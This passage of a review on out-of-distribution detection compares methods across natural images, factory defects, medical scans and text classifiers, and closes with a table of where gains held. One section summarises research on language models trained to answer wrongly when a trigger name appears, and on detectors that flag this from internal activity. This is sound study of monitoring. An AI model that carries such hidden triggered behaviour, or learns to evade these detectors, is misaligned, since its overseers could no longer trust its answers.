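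Lin and colleagues argue that a list of unseen classes no longer makes sense for models that can name almost anything. Their benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that are marginal to a scene or have an unusual form. Ten models trained on images and text did notably worse on these questions than on ordinary examples. But the benchmark measures whether the answers are right, so it doesn't show whether a model can flag the questions it will get wrong.

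### Factories and clinics

In a factory, the input to flag is often a familiar object with a defect, such as a scratched metal plate. A representation that groups all metal plates together may hide the scratch, so industrial detectors such as PatchCore compare small regions of an image instead of the whole. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* reports that PatchCore and a similar detector, SimpleNet, work well on local defects but are ineffective when the whole image changes.

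The ranking of two detection methods can reverse on industrial images, even when the test still uses new classes. GRAM scores 9 points below softmax on ImageNet's new classes, but it scored 18 points above softmax in the almond test by Krumpl and colleagues, where the new classes were other foods.

The sparse-autoencoder method scored 98.1% on chest X-rays, but the known data were ordinary photographs. Telling an X-ray from an ordinary photograph is much easier than noticing an unfamiliar disease among other X-rays. *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, concluded that findings from natural images don't carry over to medical ones. Experiments by Anthony and colleagues with ink on skin lesions suggest the same.

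### Text and the inside of language models

A request outside a chatbot's scope is the closest match in text to a new object class. For example, a bank's assistant that recognises requests about cards, loans and transfers should decline a question about the weather instead of assigning it to one of those categories. None of the three new image methods has results on this task.

Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model, after it had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The known data covered many genres, and the model classified 96.3% of it correctly. The shifted data, from a collection called SNLI, consisted only of image captions. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, four logit-based scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of the captions, about the share that random scores would accept.

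Li and colleagues count this as a failure of detection, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so the captions are a covariate shift and the model may classify many of them correctly. In a full-spectrum test, the detector should accept them. The result shows that the scores don't reflect the change of source, but it is weak evidence about how well they detect out-of-scope requests.

In a language model, the change to detect may be in how the model reaches its answer. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose studied this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). Researchers train quirky models to give systematically wrong answers in a particular circumstance, such as when a certain name appears in the prompt. The detectors learned what the model's internal activity looks like in normal use and then had to flag the cases where the model behaved differently.

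Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well, but results depended heavily on the task, and no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Even a high AUROC is hard to interpret here, because a detector might respond to the name in the prompt rather than to the change in the model's reasoning. Similarly, a detector for new objects might respond to the source of a photograph rather than to the object in it.

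### Where gains held

The table shows the gain on new classes alongside the result in each other setting. "Newer methods" means ranked activation shift, piecewise linear shaping and sparse autoencoders.

| What changes | Comparison | Measurement | Did the gain hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images count as known | Ranked activation shift over energy | AUROC gain of 2.5 points on new classes, 3.6 here | Yes, at much lower scores |
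| | Piecewise linear shaping, sparse autoencoders | Untested | Untested |
| Altered images must be flagged | Piecewise linear shaping over energy | AUROC gain of 5.0 points on new classes, 2.2 here | Less than half, mostly from one dataset |
| | Sparse autoencoders over seven detectors | Best average AUROC on both shifts | Yes, on average |
| | Ranked activation shift | Untested | Untested |
| The classifier's answer is wrong | ODIN over softmax | AUROC gain of 6.1 points for new classes, 1.8 when mistakes also count | Partly |
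| | Newer methods | Untested | Untested |
| Industrial objects replace everyday ones | GRAM over softmax | 9 points behind on ImageNet, 18 ahead on almonds | No, the order reversed |
| A familiar product has a defect | Newer methods | Untested | Untested |
| A scan shows an unfamiliar disease | Newer methods | Untested | Untested |
| Text comes from a new source | Four logit-based scores | 95.0% to 95.7% of shifted text accepted | No better than chance |
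| A request is out of scope | Newer methods | Untested | Untested |
| A language model reaches its answers differently | Many detectors of internal activity | Good on some tasks, poor on others | Varied by task |
| | Newer methods | Untested | Untested |
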